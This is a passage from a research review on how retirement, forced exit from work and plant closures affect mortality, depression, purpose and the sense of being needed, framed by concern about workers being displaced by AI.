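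In the Netherlands, by contrast, early retirement lowered men's mortality. A group of civil servants unexpectedly became eligible to retire early during a short window. In *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality*, Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2013) used this window and records covering the whole population to estimate the effect of retiring. In the published version (2017), men who retired early because of the offer became 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within five years, a large benefit for men in late middle age. Kuhn and colleagues cite a similar finding for Swedish army officers who received a targeted early retirement offer.

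Two other reforms made no detectable difference. In *Does retirement age impact mortality?*, Hernaes, Markussen and colleagues (2013) studied changes in Norway that lowered the retirement age for only some workers, and found no effect on the chance of dying before 77. In Sweden, the normal retirement age for local government workers rose by two years without any change in mortality. The Norwegian reforms moved retirement by only two to three and a half months, which weakens that evidence. If each year of earlier retirement did as much harm as in Austria, three months would add less than half a percentage point to a man's risk of early death, which is hard to detect. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Norwegian estimates for men all suggested some harm but were imprecise.

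Most of these reforms let people leave work earlier, but governments now mostly want them to work longer. A 1967 Spanish reform raised the earliest age for voluntarily claiming a pension from 60 to 65 for some people, depending on when they had first paid contributions. *The Effect of Removing Early Retirement on Mortality* (Belles-Obrero, Jiménez-Martín and Ye, 2024) found that people who lost the early option worked four months longer on average and had higher mortality. Delaying retirement therefore seems to have raised mortality in Spain, as allowing earlier retirement did in Austria.

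### Why the results differ

Both findings can be true, because each study measures the effect only on people whose plans the rule changed. The Spanish rule delayed retirement for people who would otherwise have claimed early, some of whom were probably worn out. Austria's extended benefits led men to stop working several years earlier than they otherwise would have. An extra year of work may therefore raise the risk of death for people who badly want to stop and lower it for those who don't.

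Health and social class also differed between the groups. The Dutch civil servants and Swedish officers earned more and had more education than average. The Austrian early leavers had typically done low-skilled work, and many were in poor health. Deaths clearly increased among Austrian manual workers, men with little work experience and men who had been on sick leave before 50, but not among white-collar men. The difference between subgroups was statistically significant only when men were split by sick leave, and then only barely. In the United States, deaths rose by 4.2% among unmarried men and 1.3% among married men, and the increase was clearest among men who had not finished high school.

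Leaving a hard, low-paid job may be more dangerous than leaving a comfortable one because the hard job can be a man's main source of exercise. *The Impact of Retirement on Cardiovascular Disease and Its Risk Factors* (Xue, Head and McMunn, 2019) reviewed 82 longitudinal studies and found that people who retired from physically demanding work gained weight. Activity monitors showed American men sitting still for about 15% more of the standard working day at 62, though the sample was only 92 men.

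Smoking and drinking probably matter as well. An earlier draft of the Austrian study, by Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2014), covered only manual workers and broke down their deaths by cause. Heart disease, alcohol-related disease and vehicle injuries accounted for 24% of all deaths but 78% of the extra deaths that early retirement caused. Kuhn and colleagues attributed about a third of the extra deaths directly to smoking and heavy drinking. Fitzpatrick and Moore cite another American study in which current and former smokers smoked more after 62, although the result depended on the choice of model. Deaths after plant closures have partly similar causes.

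Yet in the studies that Xue and colleagues reviewed, smoking fell or stayed the same after retirement, leisure-time exercise increased, and the results on drinking were unclear. Harmful changes may be common only among the kind of men whom the Austrian and American rules led to retire. This would fit the Dutch result if better-off civil servants used their free time in healthier ways, but Bloemen and colleagues' estimate doesn't show what the men did.

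Lost income explains less of the rise in Austrian deaths than one might expect, because benefits and pensions replaced most of the men's earnings. Their total income from age 50 to 73 fell by only about 1%. However, their income dropped between 53 and 58, and their deaths rose most steeply between 55 and 58. A temporary shortage of money therefore remains a possible cause, especially for men with no savings. The form of the payment may also have mattered. Many Austrian men left work and went on unemployment benefits, whereas the Dutch civil servants went straight into retirement. Unemployed people report much lower status than retirees, but nobody has tested whether this difference affected deaths.

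The evidence also conflicts on whether forced exits are more dangerous than chosen ones. The 2014 draft used rules on severance pay to guess which men had left voluntarily, and found extra deaths only among those who had lost their jobs. The 2019 version compared men whose firms closed with men whose firms did not, and found that a year of early retirement was about equally harmful to both. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that choice in itself doesn't seem to matter. This is a weak test, however, because other research on the same programme found that it led to more layoffs, so many of the men in surviving firms may also have had no choice. The comparison shows only that leaving because a firm closed was no worse than leaving a surviving firm, for whatever reason.

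The American data can't show whether retirement affects women's mortality, because few women stopped work at 62. The Austrian data can, because women there retired even earlier than men, and the estimated effect on their deaths was close to zero. To explain this, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that women cope better with major life events, change their habits less harmfully or suffer less from losing status. These explanations are guesses, because the records measure none of these things.

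### What deaths can show about losing a role

People who stop work lose a role, but they also lose a wage, a commute, an employer's demands and a daily routine. A change in the death rate combines the effects of all these losses. If leaving a stressful job protects a man's heart but losing his position makes him drink, the two effects may cancel out, and a retirement reform will appear not to have changed mortality. Losing the role may therefore do harm even when a study finds no change in deaths, and any extra deaths may have another cause, such as lost income.

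In the American study, household income and health insurance stayed about the same at 62, so neither is likely to have caused the sudden rise in deaths. That leaves daily activity, habits, company and the role itself, which are hard to separate. Deaths rose most among unmarried men, some of whom may have depended on work for company and the sense that somebody expected them. They also increased their smoking more than married men did. Losing the role may have led some of them to smoke more, but death certificates don't record why a person smoked.

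Retirement can also affect mortality differently from other measures of health. *The causal effect of retirement on health* (2022) pools 576 results from 61 studies with causal designs. Retirement worsened health in 15% of the results and improved it in 36%, and the biggest source of difference between results was whether a study measured deaths or another health outcome. Other studies have found fewer depressive symptoms among people who retire at the pension age. A labourer could be happier after leaving work but at greater risk of a heart attack, because he now sits for most of the day.

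A reform could isolate the effect of losing a role only if it ended other people's reliance on someone without changing that person's pay or daily activity. The closest case is a group of unemployed Germans who became more satisfied with life when they retired, but they had already lost their jobs, and the finding is about life satisfaction, not survival.

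## Choosing to stop and being made to stop

The studies of depression and mortality mostly group people by when they stopped work. Grouping them by whether they wanted to stop should show more clearly whom retirement harms, but only if researchers can define and measure wanting to stop.

### What counts as a choice

Involuntary retirement is retirement that the person reports as forced. Marabini, Henkens and van Solinge (2026), in *Involuntary retirement and organizational climates*, also take this view, quoting a 1986 definition of it as "the individual's perception of the degree to which he or she retired voluntarily". Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults*, go by circumstances instead, counting people whom a closure, a layoff, a family problem or ill health forced out before the regular retirement age.

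Some people count as involuntary retirees under one definition but not the other. A man whose factory closes in the month he had planned to retire was forced out by circumstances but may be content. A lecturer whose contract ends automatically at the pension age has left at the regular time but may have wanted to work ten more years.

Buyouts are harder to classify. Suppose a firm is cutting a fifth of its staff and offers a 61-year-old engineer a year's pay if she resigns by June. If she refuses, she may lose her job in September with much less money. She signs, and the firm records a voluntary departure, although she chose only how to leave. A reasonable test is whether she would have stopped then if the job had stayed open on the same terms and she had been well enough to do it. If not, the firm forced her out, even though she was right to take the money.

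Asked whether they wanted to retire when they did, some people might answer "probably not quite yet". Someone who meant to leave at 62 and accepts an offer at 61 has lost a little control over the decision, while someone who meant to work until 70 and accepts the same offer has lost a lot. Surveys therefore need an answer between yes and no.

### What surveys ask

Marabini and colleagues used a Dutch survey that asked retired people, "Was your decision to stop working voluntary or not?" Of 3,735 retirees, 26% said it was partly or fully involuntary, and the study counted both answers as involuntary. *Retirement as risk or relief* (Hansson, Berg and colleagues, 2025) followed Swedes born between 1949 and 1955. About 66% said they had completely chosen when to retire, 28% felt partly forced and 6% had no choice at all. The share of forced retirements in Sweden is therefore either 6% or 34%,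 depending on whether people who felt partly forced are counted. *Predictors of Retirement Voluntariness Using Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging Data* (MacLean, Wolfson and colleagues, 2024) found that 28% of 2,080 recent retirees in Canada thought their retirement was involuntary.

People feel forced to retire for different reasons. In the Dutch survey, 7% of all retirees felt forced out by reaching the state pension age, when most employment contracts there end. Another 6% cited pressure from their employer, 5% cited poor health, and 4% cited both. People with two or more chronic conditions had almost six times the odds of being forced out by illness. Managers had about twice the odds of being pushed out by their employer, and people with an academic education had about twice the odds of feeling forced out by the pension age. An average for "involuntary retirees" therefore combines people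 too ill to work with professionals who would happily have kept working.

People's later mood may affect whether they say they were forced to retire. Someone who is depressed two years after retiring may remember a hint from the boss as pressure to leave, in which case the depression caused the report of forced retirement, not the reverse. The Swedish survey gives some reason to worry about this, because it asked the question every year and some people's answers changed. About 36% of the variation was between the same person's answers in different years, and the rest was between people. Some of the change has other causes, since the survey reduced the number of possible answers from five to three and some people retired more than once. But Hansson and colleagues averaged each person's answers over all the years, so their measure includes any effect of mood on memory.

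The answers also reflect real constraints. The Dutch government suspended compulsory retirement for civil servants between 2008 and 2019, and those who retired under the suspension had 0.15 times the odds of saying that the pension age had forced them out.

Asking people about their plans before they stop working is a better safeguard against biased memory. *When Life Doesn't Go as Planned* (Abrams and Mehta, 2019) used an American survey of 10,557 people aged 51 and over who had estimated their chance of working full time at 62, and compared their forecasts with what they were doing at that age. In the 2021 version of this analysis, which Zhai and colleagues include in their review, people who were unexpectedly out of work had 1.16 times the risk of depressive symptoms (interval 1.01 to 1.33). In a Korean study of voluntary and involuntary retirement, the figures were 1.31 for men and 1.58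 for women. Biased memory could explain part of the difference between the two studies. But forecasts are only a rough measure of whether people were forced to stop, because someone who expected to be working at 62 may have changed her mind after an inheritance.

### Forced retirement and depression

The d = 0.180 that Li and colleagues found for involuntary retirement has an interval from 0.061 to 0.299. At a 10% baseline, it means about 35 more cases of depression per 1,000 (between 11 and 63). Zhai and colleagues, who compared forced retirees with people in work, estimated a relative risk of depression of 1.31 (1.13 to 1.51). At the same 10% baseline, that is

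0.10 × 1.31 = 13.1%

or about 31 more cases per 1,000 (between 13 and 51). The two estimates agree well, although they may rest partly on the same studies.

The difference between forced and chosen retirement is less certain. For voluntary retirement, Li and colleagues found d = 0.086, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.190. This overlaps heavily with the interval for involuntary retirement, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Retirement because of regulations, such as a legal retirement age, had an effect close to zero (d = 0.009), which contrasts more clearly with involuntary retirement. This counts slightly against the idea that choice explains everything, because nobody chooses a legal retirement age. But its effect may be small because people can see it coming for decades and it applies to their colleagues too.

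Zhai and colleagues' figure of 1.31 rests on only four samples from three papers. One of these, from Estonia, seems to have measured unemployment rather than retirement. A larger problem is that depression may also lead to forced retirement. In the six samples they pooled to test this, depressed people had 1.70 times the risk (1.28 to 2.25).

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Take 1,000 workers, 100 of them depressed. Forced retirement happens to 17% of the depressed workers and 10% of the others, which gives the ratio of 1.70, and it has no effect on anyone's mood. That makes 107 forced retirees, of whom 17 are depressed. A few years later, half of all the depressed people have recovered and 5% of the rest have become depressed, whether or not they retired. The shares with depression are now:

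- forced retirees: (8.5 + 4.5) ÷ 107 = 12.1%
- everyone else: (41.5 + 40.5) ÷ 893 = 9.2%

Forced retirees have 1.32 times the risk of depression, practically the same as in the review, although forced retirement did nothing to them.

The 1.70 is probably too high for this purpose. Several of the studies behind it measured early retirement or disability pensions, and people can get a disability pension because of depression, so the depression may have come first. One Finnish study of disability retirement found a ratio of 4.23. Without it, the pooled figure drops to 1.43, and the same example then gives forced retirees 1.20 times the risk of depression. Studies can also reduce this problem by adjusting for earlier depression or counting only new cases. Zhai and colleagues excluded research on people already taking antidepressants or having hospital treatment for depression, but many depressed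 people receive neither. The adjustments listed for the Korean samples include income and general health but not earlier depression. The 1.31 is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the harm, and a good part of the extra risk may reflect depression that began before retirement.

Following the same people from work into retirement gives better evidence. In Hansson and colleagues' data, which cover up to nine yearly interviews, depressive symptoms fell slightly on average when people retired, but less among those who felt forced. Averaged over the whole study, the gap in symptoms between people who felt forced and those who did not was 0.43 on the model's scale. The gap in how much their symptoms changed from full-time work to full retirement was about 0.12. Most of the difference between forced and willing retirees therefore reflects differences between the people rather than a change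 that occurred when they retired.

Some forced exits do seem to harm people. For people who felt forced out at 69, Hansson and colleagues estimated that depressive symptoms rose by 0.11 standard deviations for each of the three steps between working and full retirement, or about a third of a standard deviation in total. If 10% of them were above the cut-off before, about 17% would be above it afterwards. People still working at 69 are likely to enjoy their work, so they have more to lose. For people forced to retire early, any relief at leaving a job they could no longer manage seems to have offset the harm. However, the study's direct test of whether being forced out does more harm at older ages was not significant, so the contrast may arise mainly because people who retire late generally gain less from retirement.

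### When the workplace closes

Studies of plant closures avoid the problem of earlier depression. The most detailed is *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011). It used Danish registers to find 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 with steady work histories who were working full time at private firms that closed between 1986 and 2002. The comparison group came from plants that were neither closing nor shrinking.

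Men in closing plants were not typical, since they were more likely to have joined recently and to work in small or new firms. Browning and Heinesen corrected for this by estimating each man's probability p of being in a plant about to close, using his age, education, wage, family, industry and past hospital stays. They then gave each man in the comparison group a weight of

p ÷ (1 − p)

so that a man with a 5% chance counted as about 0.05 of a person and a man with a 20% chance counted as 0.25. After this weighting, the two groups were almost identical on everything the registers recorded.

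In the year of the closure, 0.363% of the displaced men died, compared with 0.197% of the others, a rate 84% higher, or 17 extra deaths for every 10,000 men. Chan and colleagues report that the figure in the published version is 79%. The gap in the death rate shrank over the next 20 years but did not close. Mortality over the whole period was 10% higher in the 2011 version and 11% higher in the published one. Those averages include the bad early years, and in years 16 to 20 alone the death rate was about 7% higher. By then, 11.7% of the displaced men had died, against 10.6% of the others, which is 111 extra deaths per 10,000. Since the number of extra deaths kept growing, the closures did not simply bring forward deaths that were about to happen anyway.

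The causes of death are consistent with shock and stress. In the first year, the displaced men died of circulatory disease at 2.4 times the expected rate and by suicide at 4.3 times. The suicide ratio is very uncertain because only 15 of the men killed themselves that year, and after 20 years the two groups no longer differed clearly in suicides. Deaths from alcohol-related disease also rose early. There was no clear effect on cancer deaths, as one would expect if stress caused the rise and not a hidden difference in health.

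Other studies agree about the first years but not about the later ones. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) reports that long-serving men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s had a death rate 50 to 100% higher the following year, and still 10 to 15% higher after 20 years. If that continued, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. A Swedish study that Browning and Heinesen discuss found extra deaths among men for four years and none after that.

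Some of the harm falls on people who did not lose a job. *In Sickness and in Health* (2020) estimates 27 extra deaths within five years and 115 within two decades for every 10,000 men displaced. About 40% of these were deaths of the men's partners.

The money and support available to displaced workers seem to affect how depressed they become. Chan and colleagues describe a study of the Great Recession in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Americans with savings were much better protected than those without, while in Europe wealth made no difference, which suggests that public support protected Europeans as savings protected Americans. The two regions differ in other ways, though, including how much people value work. Comparisons within the United States also suggest that support helps, since unemployment did less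 harm to people's self-rated health and raised suicide risk less in states with more generous unemployment benefits.

The American evidence on depression is mixed. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a review, includes a study of 6,867 older Americans between 1994 and 2002 that found no link between losing a job in a business closure and depressive symptoms. Another study, which used data from the same survey between 1992 and 1994, found a link between involuntary job loss in general and depressive symptoms. The first study covered mostly good years for the American labour market, when laid-off workers could more easily find another job. This may be why it found no link, which would fit the Danish result that closures led to more deaths among men where local unemployment was high.

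Finding another job does not always undo the damage. Chan and colleagues cite research on "scarring", in which people stay less satisfied with life after they return to work. An American study with newer methods cast doubt on whether scarring exists, but a German study with the same methods found effects that lasted at least five years.

### Reaching an age when nobody expects you to work

When a workplace closes, workers lose their income, routine, colleagues and status all at once. People who go straight from unemployment into retirement have already lost most of these, and only their status changes, from unemployed to retired.

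Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, although their pensions paid about the same as their benefits and their daily routines and social contacts were roughly unchanged. Chan and colleagues also describe a study of several European countries, which found that depression among unemployed people fell by 23% when they passed their country's early retirement age, without a significant rise in state payments or social activity. If 20% of them had been depressed beforehand, that would mean about 46 fewer cases per 1,000.

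Chan and colleagues attribute both improvements to the norm to work. People see retirement as earned, so retirees no longer have to justify not working, even when their days are as empty as before.

Other explanations remain possible. Retirement also ends job applications, rejections and dealings with the benefits office, and a pension for life is more secure than a benefit of the same amount that an official can stop. Both changes would make people happier even if their neighbours thought no differently of them. The norm and the job search are hard to separate, because welfare states enforce the norm by requiring people to look for work. Both studies are also European. Chan and colleagues suggest that in countries with weaker safety nets, such as the United States, unemployment may hurt more through lost money and health insurance.

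Two other kinds of evidence support the role of the norm to work. In a meta-analysis of 29 studies, unemployment harmed wellbeing more in countries where that norm was stronger. Unemployment also seems to do less harm when it is common. In a British study, it harmed people's psychological wellbeing less if their partner, the other adults in their household or people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. This suggests that people judge themselves by those around them, since high regional unemployment makes jobs harder to find and would otherwise be expected to make unemployed people feel worse.

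Widespread job loss can still be harmful. The Danish men were more likely to die after a closure when local unemployment was high, which is the opposite of what the British result might suggest. Both can be true, since being surrounded by other unemployed people may remove the shame of having no job but doesn't provide a new one. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which people who still had jobs also became less happy as unemployment rose around them, perhaps because they feared for their own jobs or stayed in ones they would otherwise have left.

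Unlike younger workers, older workers can leave a bad labour market by retiring. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*, a review, describes two studies of 13 European countries in which retirement protected people against depressive symptoms, especially blue-collar workers in regions that the financial crisis had hit hard. A steelworker who loses his job in such a region at 63 can call himself retired, while a colleague laid off at 45 faces another twenty years of people asking what he does for work.

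### Being made to carry on

People can also be stuck in a role they want to leave. When a government raises the pension age, some people who had planned to stop must keep working because they cannot afford to retire. For them, we can reverse the test for the engineer with the buyout and ask whether they would have stopped by now under the old rules.

In Spain, people who lost the option of retiring early had higher mortality. Swedish data suggest that such people may also miss a fall in depressive symptoms. Hansson and colleagues estimated that, among people who retired at 61, symptoms fell by 0.10 standard deviations for each step towards full retirement, or about 0.3 from full work to full retirement. They found no improvement among people who retired at 69. People who retire at 61 start out in worse mental health, and if retirement itself helps them, a rule that keeps them working longer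 delays that improvement.

Much of this probably depends on the quality of the job. *Class and Health Inequality in Later Life* reports a comparison of similar older people who kept working, some in good jobs and others in poor ones, meaning jobs with too little pay, security, support or prospects for the effort they took. Depression scores and self-rated health improved in the good jobs relative to the poor ones. So a higher pension age may do considerable harm to people in poor jobs, such as cleaners, without harming people in good jobs, such as engineers.

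Abrams and Mehta's results look more reassuring. Americans who had expected to be retired at 62 but were still working had no more depressive symptoms than those who had correctly expected to be working. But the survey did not distinguish people who were still working because their savings had collapsed from people who had been promoted and were enjoying their jobs. If many people were glad to stay on, the overall result could hide distress among those who had no choice.

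Research on mothers separates these cases better because it records what people want. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which mothers' wellbeing depended mainly on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers at home who wanted a job were the worst off, worse off even than mothers who worked out of financial need but would have preferred to be at home. The study covered younger women with children, and the same may not hold for a 64-year-old with a bad back.

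### Stopping by degrees

Gradual exit means cutting hours, moving to lighter duties or drawing a pension while still doing some work. In theory, it makes losing a role easier because people have time to build up other parts of their lives before the job ends. It also gives them more control over the timing.

Many people retire gradually when they can. In the Swedish study, about 24% of participants in 2019 were drawing a pension and still working, although the most common path was to go directly from work to full retirement. About half of the 24% already thought of themselves as retirees. Hansson and colleagues tested whether wellbeing changed most when people started drawing a pension, began to think of themselves as retired, or stopped work altogether. Of the three, thinking of oneself as retired best fitted most of the health measures. But a model that treated retirement as a series of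 steps generally did better than any of them, so wellbeing seems to change over the whole process rather than on the last day at work. These tests compared definitions of retirement, so they do not show whether people who left gradually did better than people who left at once.

Wu's Chinese study did compare the two, but the gradual leavers, who did better, were also richer, healthier and better educated. This problem is likely wherever gradual exit is a privilege. Marabini and colleagues note that employers often negotiate work after the pension age individually and favour employees with valuable skills. An employee who can negotiate a three-day week at 64 is probably healthier and has more savings than one who cannot, and would have had an easier retirement anyway.

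In their own data, employees who rated their employer's willingness to adapt their work a point higher than their colleagues did had 0.71 times the odds of being forced out by illness. The same was true of being forced out by pressure from the employer. Adapting the work could mean shorter hours, a lighter load or better equipment. The survey asked about this before people retired, so their later mood cannot have affected their answers. But employers may be more accommodating to people they want to keep.

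Lottery winners are a good guide to what people choose when money is no obstacle. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89% of winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners stayed in their jobs but took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Older winners were the most likely to retire.

These people all chose their own pace, so the benefit of leaving gradually may come largely from having the choice. A 63-year-old whose employer cuts her week to two days against her wishes is also leaving gradually, but she has less money and less work than she wanted, and no more say than if she had been dismissed.

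## Purpose and the sense of being needed

Depression scores and death records measure how badly people fare after they stop working, but not what they miss. Commentators on AI often call this meaning, a word they use for several losses at once. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, writes about people "whose work told them who they were", then calls the same people "no longer needed", then quotes the comedian Jon Stewart on retirees who die because they have lost their purpose. Identity, being needed and purpose are different, and a person can lose one and keep the other two.

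### Three losses in one word

Purpose in life means having aims. A widely used questionnaire asks people how far they agree with seven statements. Someone can agree with one of them, "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life", without being useful to anyone.

Occupational identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from their job. One retiree interviewed for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability* had always defined themselves largely by their work, and now said, "I am JUST retired".

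Being needed is the belief that others rely on one's contribution and would miss it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this mattering in *Self-worth systems in aging societies*. They distinguish it from receiving help, since an old person may get a great deal of care and still feel that nobody needs her.

A retired surveyor who is building a boat, learning Portuguese and planning to walk the whole coast would score high on purpose, but nobody else would be worse off if he gave it all up tomorrow. A woman who dropped her own plans to look after her disabled brother may feel that her life has no direction, even though he can't manage without her. A retired judge whom the neighbours still call "Judge" has kept his identity, although nobody brings him cases.

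The hardest case is an employee whose work a machine could do equally well. Suppose a payroll clerk pays two hundred colleagues on time every month. She is proud of her record and knows what she is doing each day and why. But if she left, the firm could switch to software over a weekend. Her colleagues rely on her work but would not miss it, so she meets only half of the definition of being needed. Little of the research on retirement applies to her, because it compares people who have jobs with people who don't.

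### Purpose after retirement

Retired people report less purpose in life than people who work. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) cite a 2002 meta-analysis of 2,858 people that found a negative correlation between retirement and purpose. In *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, Best and Hill (2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60. The fully retired reported less purpose than those still working, while the partly retired reported about as much as workers. In *Evaluating eight-year trajectories for sense of purpose*, Hill and Weston (2019) followed 4,234 older Americans and found that purpose declined over time on average, although retirees varied widely.

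These findings could have other causes, so Yemiscigil and colleagues made a pension-age comparison. They took 8,113 people from a national survey who had answered the purpose questions at least twice, four years apart, between 2006 and 2016. They left out anyone who reported being unemployed, disabled or out of the labour force. Reaching the early pension age of 62 raised the probability of being retired by 17 percentage points. Reaching the age for a full pension, between 65 and 67, raised it by 10 points. The sign of the result changed with the method:

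| Comparison | Difference in purpose (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees and workers on one date | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| The same people before and after retiring | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| People who retired because they reached a pension age | +0.32 | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| The same, retired for up to four years | +0.37 | 0.08 to 0.66 |
| The same, retired for four to eight years | +0.20 | −0.15 to 0.55 |

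A gain of 0.32 standard deviations is about 0.29 points on a scale from 1 to 6, roughly what a person would gain by answering two of the seven statements one step more positively. This gain is larger than the fall in depressive symptoms that researchers found with the same kind of comparison in Europe, but the estimate is less precise, and the true gain could be very small.

Yemiscigil and colleagues think that the negative figures are wrong because illness and bereavement both reduce purpose and make people retire. Part of the difference may have another source, because the positive figure covers only people who retired because of the pension rules. Suppose that 30 of every 100 retirees did so and gained 0.32, and that −0.08 is the true average for all 100. The other 70 must then have changed by

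(−0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32) ÷ 0.7 ≈ −0.25

In that case, most retirees lost some purpose, and the pension-age comparison missed them. Both explanations probably contribute, but the data can't show how much each one does.

Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the gain in purpose came from people of lower socioeconomic status who left unsatisfying jobs. Compared with the whole sample, people who retired because of the early pension were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a degree and 48% less likely to have above-median earnings. But the researchers did not estimate the gain separately for satisfied and dissatisfied workers, so these figures don't establish that dissatisfied workers gained more. People who retired because they had reached the full pension age resembled the rest of the sample, except that more of them were women.

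The conclusion is still plausible. Yemiscigil and colleagues measured job satisfaction with questions about things such as freedom, recognition and security, so many people with low scores would have had little control over their work. Someone who spends forty hours a week on tasks she thinks pointless loses little purpose by retiring, and she gains time to look for it elsewhere. It is less clear whether the gain lasts. The estimate for later years is smaller, but its interval includes both zero and the earlier gain of 0.37.

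Hill and Weston, who used the same American survey, found signs that the purpose scale works differently for workers and retirees. One of its statements is "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me". An office manager may think of meetings when she answers it at 60 and of her garden at 64. Some of the change in her score would then come from the different activities she had in mind, which could bias the results in either direction.

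### When a job is who you are

People whose job was a large part of who they were should suffer more when it ends than people who worked only for the money. *Depressive symptoms across the retirement transition in men and women* (Hed, Berg and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 527 Swedes who were working in 2015 and retired fully within the next four years. On average, both men and women had fewer depressive symptoms in the early years of retirement.

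Before people retired, the survey had asked about two attitudes that researchers often group together as the importance of work in a person's life. One was basing self-esteem on performance ("My self-esteem is influenced by my workplace performance"), and the other was finding the work meaningful ("I feel that the work I do is important"). People whose self-esteem depended on their performance had more depressive symptoms, but people who found their work meaningful had fewer, and this link was stronger among men. A salesman who needs good monthly figures to feel adequate loses them when he retires, whereas a retired nurse can still think that nursing matters.

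However, Hed and colleagues appear to have related these attitudes to people's general level of symptoms, not to how much their symptoms changed when they retired. Someone who needs good figures to feel adequate is probably anxious while working, and may get as much relief from retirement as anyone else. Hed and colleagues also left out people who retired gradually, who had been unemployed or disabled the year before, or who missed any of the five yearly surveys. The 527 people who remained probably include few of those who found retirement hardest.

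In the same study, people who had more difficulty adjusting to retirement also had more depressive symptoms. To measure this difficulty, the study asked people to rate statements such as "I miss my work identity", "I don't have many meaningful tasks or roles now that I am retired" and "I miss the socialising and day-to-day structure of working life". It averaged the ratings into one score, so a judge who misses his title and a surveyor who misses his colleagues could have the same score. Depressed people are also more likely to agree with all of the statements.

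*Fading authority, rising depression* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,102 retirees in China, 19% of whom had led a work unit, a state employer that once ran much of its employees' lives. After adjustment, these former leaders, who had a great deal of status to lose, scored 0.61 points higher than other retirees on a depression scale from 9 to 27. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to raise the share of people scoring above a cut-off from 10% to about 14%.

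The exact size of this gap is doubtful because, in the same model, living with one's children lowers the score by 6.7 points, more than two standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The gap was 0.51 points before any adjustment, so its existence does not depend on the questionable parts of the model. A more basic weakness is that Zhang and colleagues compared leaders with other retirees in 2016 and 2018, when participants were 70 on average, and had no measurements from when the leaders were in office. The leaders may already have been more depressed then, since their jobs were stressful.

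Another Chinese study, *The Positive Impact of Having Served as a Danwei Leader*, links having led a work unit to higher life satisfaction after retirement. Both findings could be true. A former factory director may look back on a successful career and judge his life a good one, yet sleep badly and feel lonely in the week he fills in the questionnaire.

Hills cites the Swedish study and the one by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that people who rise higher in their careers suffer more when they retire. He doesn't mention that depressive symptoms fell on average in the Swedish study. That study also didn't measure how far anyone had risen, and a cleaner's self-esteem can depend on doing the job well, just as a chief executive's can. People who judge themselves by their performance seem to be at greater risk of depression, but it is uncertain whether retirement is the cause. These data show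 no sign that caring about one's work makes retirement worse.

### Feeling useless and dying sooner

The largest studies of feeling useless come from the Chinese Longitudinal Healthy Longevity Survey, which asks people aged 65 and over, "with age, do you feel more useless?" *Changes in perceived uselessness and risks for mortality* (Zhao, Dupre and colleagues, 2017) followed 10,051 people who had answered twice, three years apart. Over three years of follow-up, 38% of those who had felt useless always or often at both interviews died, compared with 20% of those who had seldom or never felt it.

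Some of this difference arises because the people who felt useless were older. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and place of residence, their death rate was 1.80 times as high. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted separately for four other sets of factors. The ratio fell to 1.73 with family circumstances, 1.68 with schooling, occupation and money, 1.39 with habits such as smoking, exercise and social activity, and 1.26 with physical health and state of mind. With everything included, it was 1.16, and the interval (1.00 to 1.35) only just excludes no difference.

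Illness could produce this pattern even if feeling useless had no effect on survival. A grandmother with heart failure, for example, might become too breathless to cook for the family or collect the children from school, feel useless, and die of heart failure two years later. Her survey answer would have predicted her death because it reflected the state of her heart. The survey also asked people whether they felt more useless with age, not whether anybody depended on them, so their answers could easily reflect poor health. About 15% of participants could not answer, mostly because of poor health, and three-quarters of those who could not answer at either interview died.

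But the figure of 1.16 may also be too low. Zhao, Sautter and colleagues (2017), in *Self-perceived uselessness and associated factors among older adults in China*, suggest that feeling useless could damage health by leading people to exercise less, put off seeing a doctor or lose confidence in their ability to cope, or through the physical effects of stress. If someone stops exercising because she feels useless, adjusting for exercise removes part of the harm from the estimate. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from nothing to a substantial increase in the risk of death.

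In the fully adjusted results, people who sometimes felt useless at both interviews had a slightly higher death rate (1.22) than people who felt it always or often (1.16). This counts against a strong effect, because if feeling useless shortened lives, we would expect feeling it more often to do more harm. However, the two intervals overlap so much that the order may be due to chance.

Research outside China has found similar results. In one American study of people aged 70 to 79, short-term changes in how they saw their own ageing predicted death. Other studies in China and western countries have linked feeling useless to later disability, chronic disease and slower recovery from illness. These studies have the same problem, because the early stages of a disabling disease can make a person less able to help others long before a doctor diagnoses it.

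These results also come from a particular group. The Chinese participants were 85 on average, and only 8% had worked in a professional or administrative job. Most had probably lost their usefulness gradually, through frailty. A healthy 55-year-old accountant replaced by software would lose it for a different reason, and could still be useful in some other way. Tara Gruenewald, an American researcher on ageing quoted in KFF Health News' *Soul Purpose*, thinks older people often lose "not a desire to contribute meaningfully to others but the opportunity".

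### Replaceable while still employed

The payroll clerk has lost something even though she still has her job. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to study how this loss affects wages, jobs and the technology that companies choose to develop. Workers in the model value pay, producing something useful, and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task leaves the work just as useful but reduces the difference the worker makes, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

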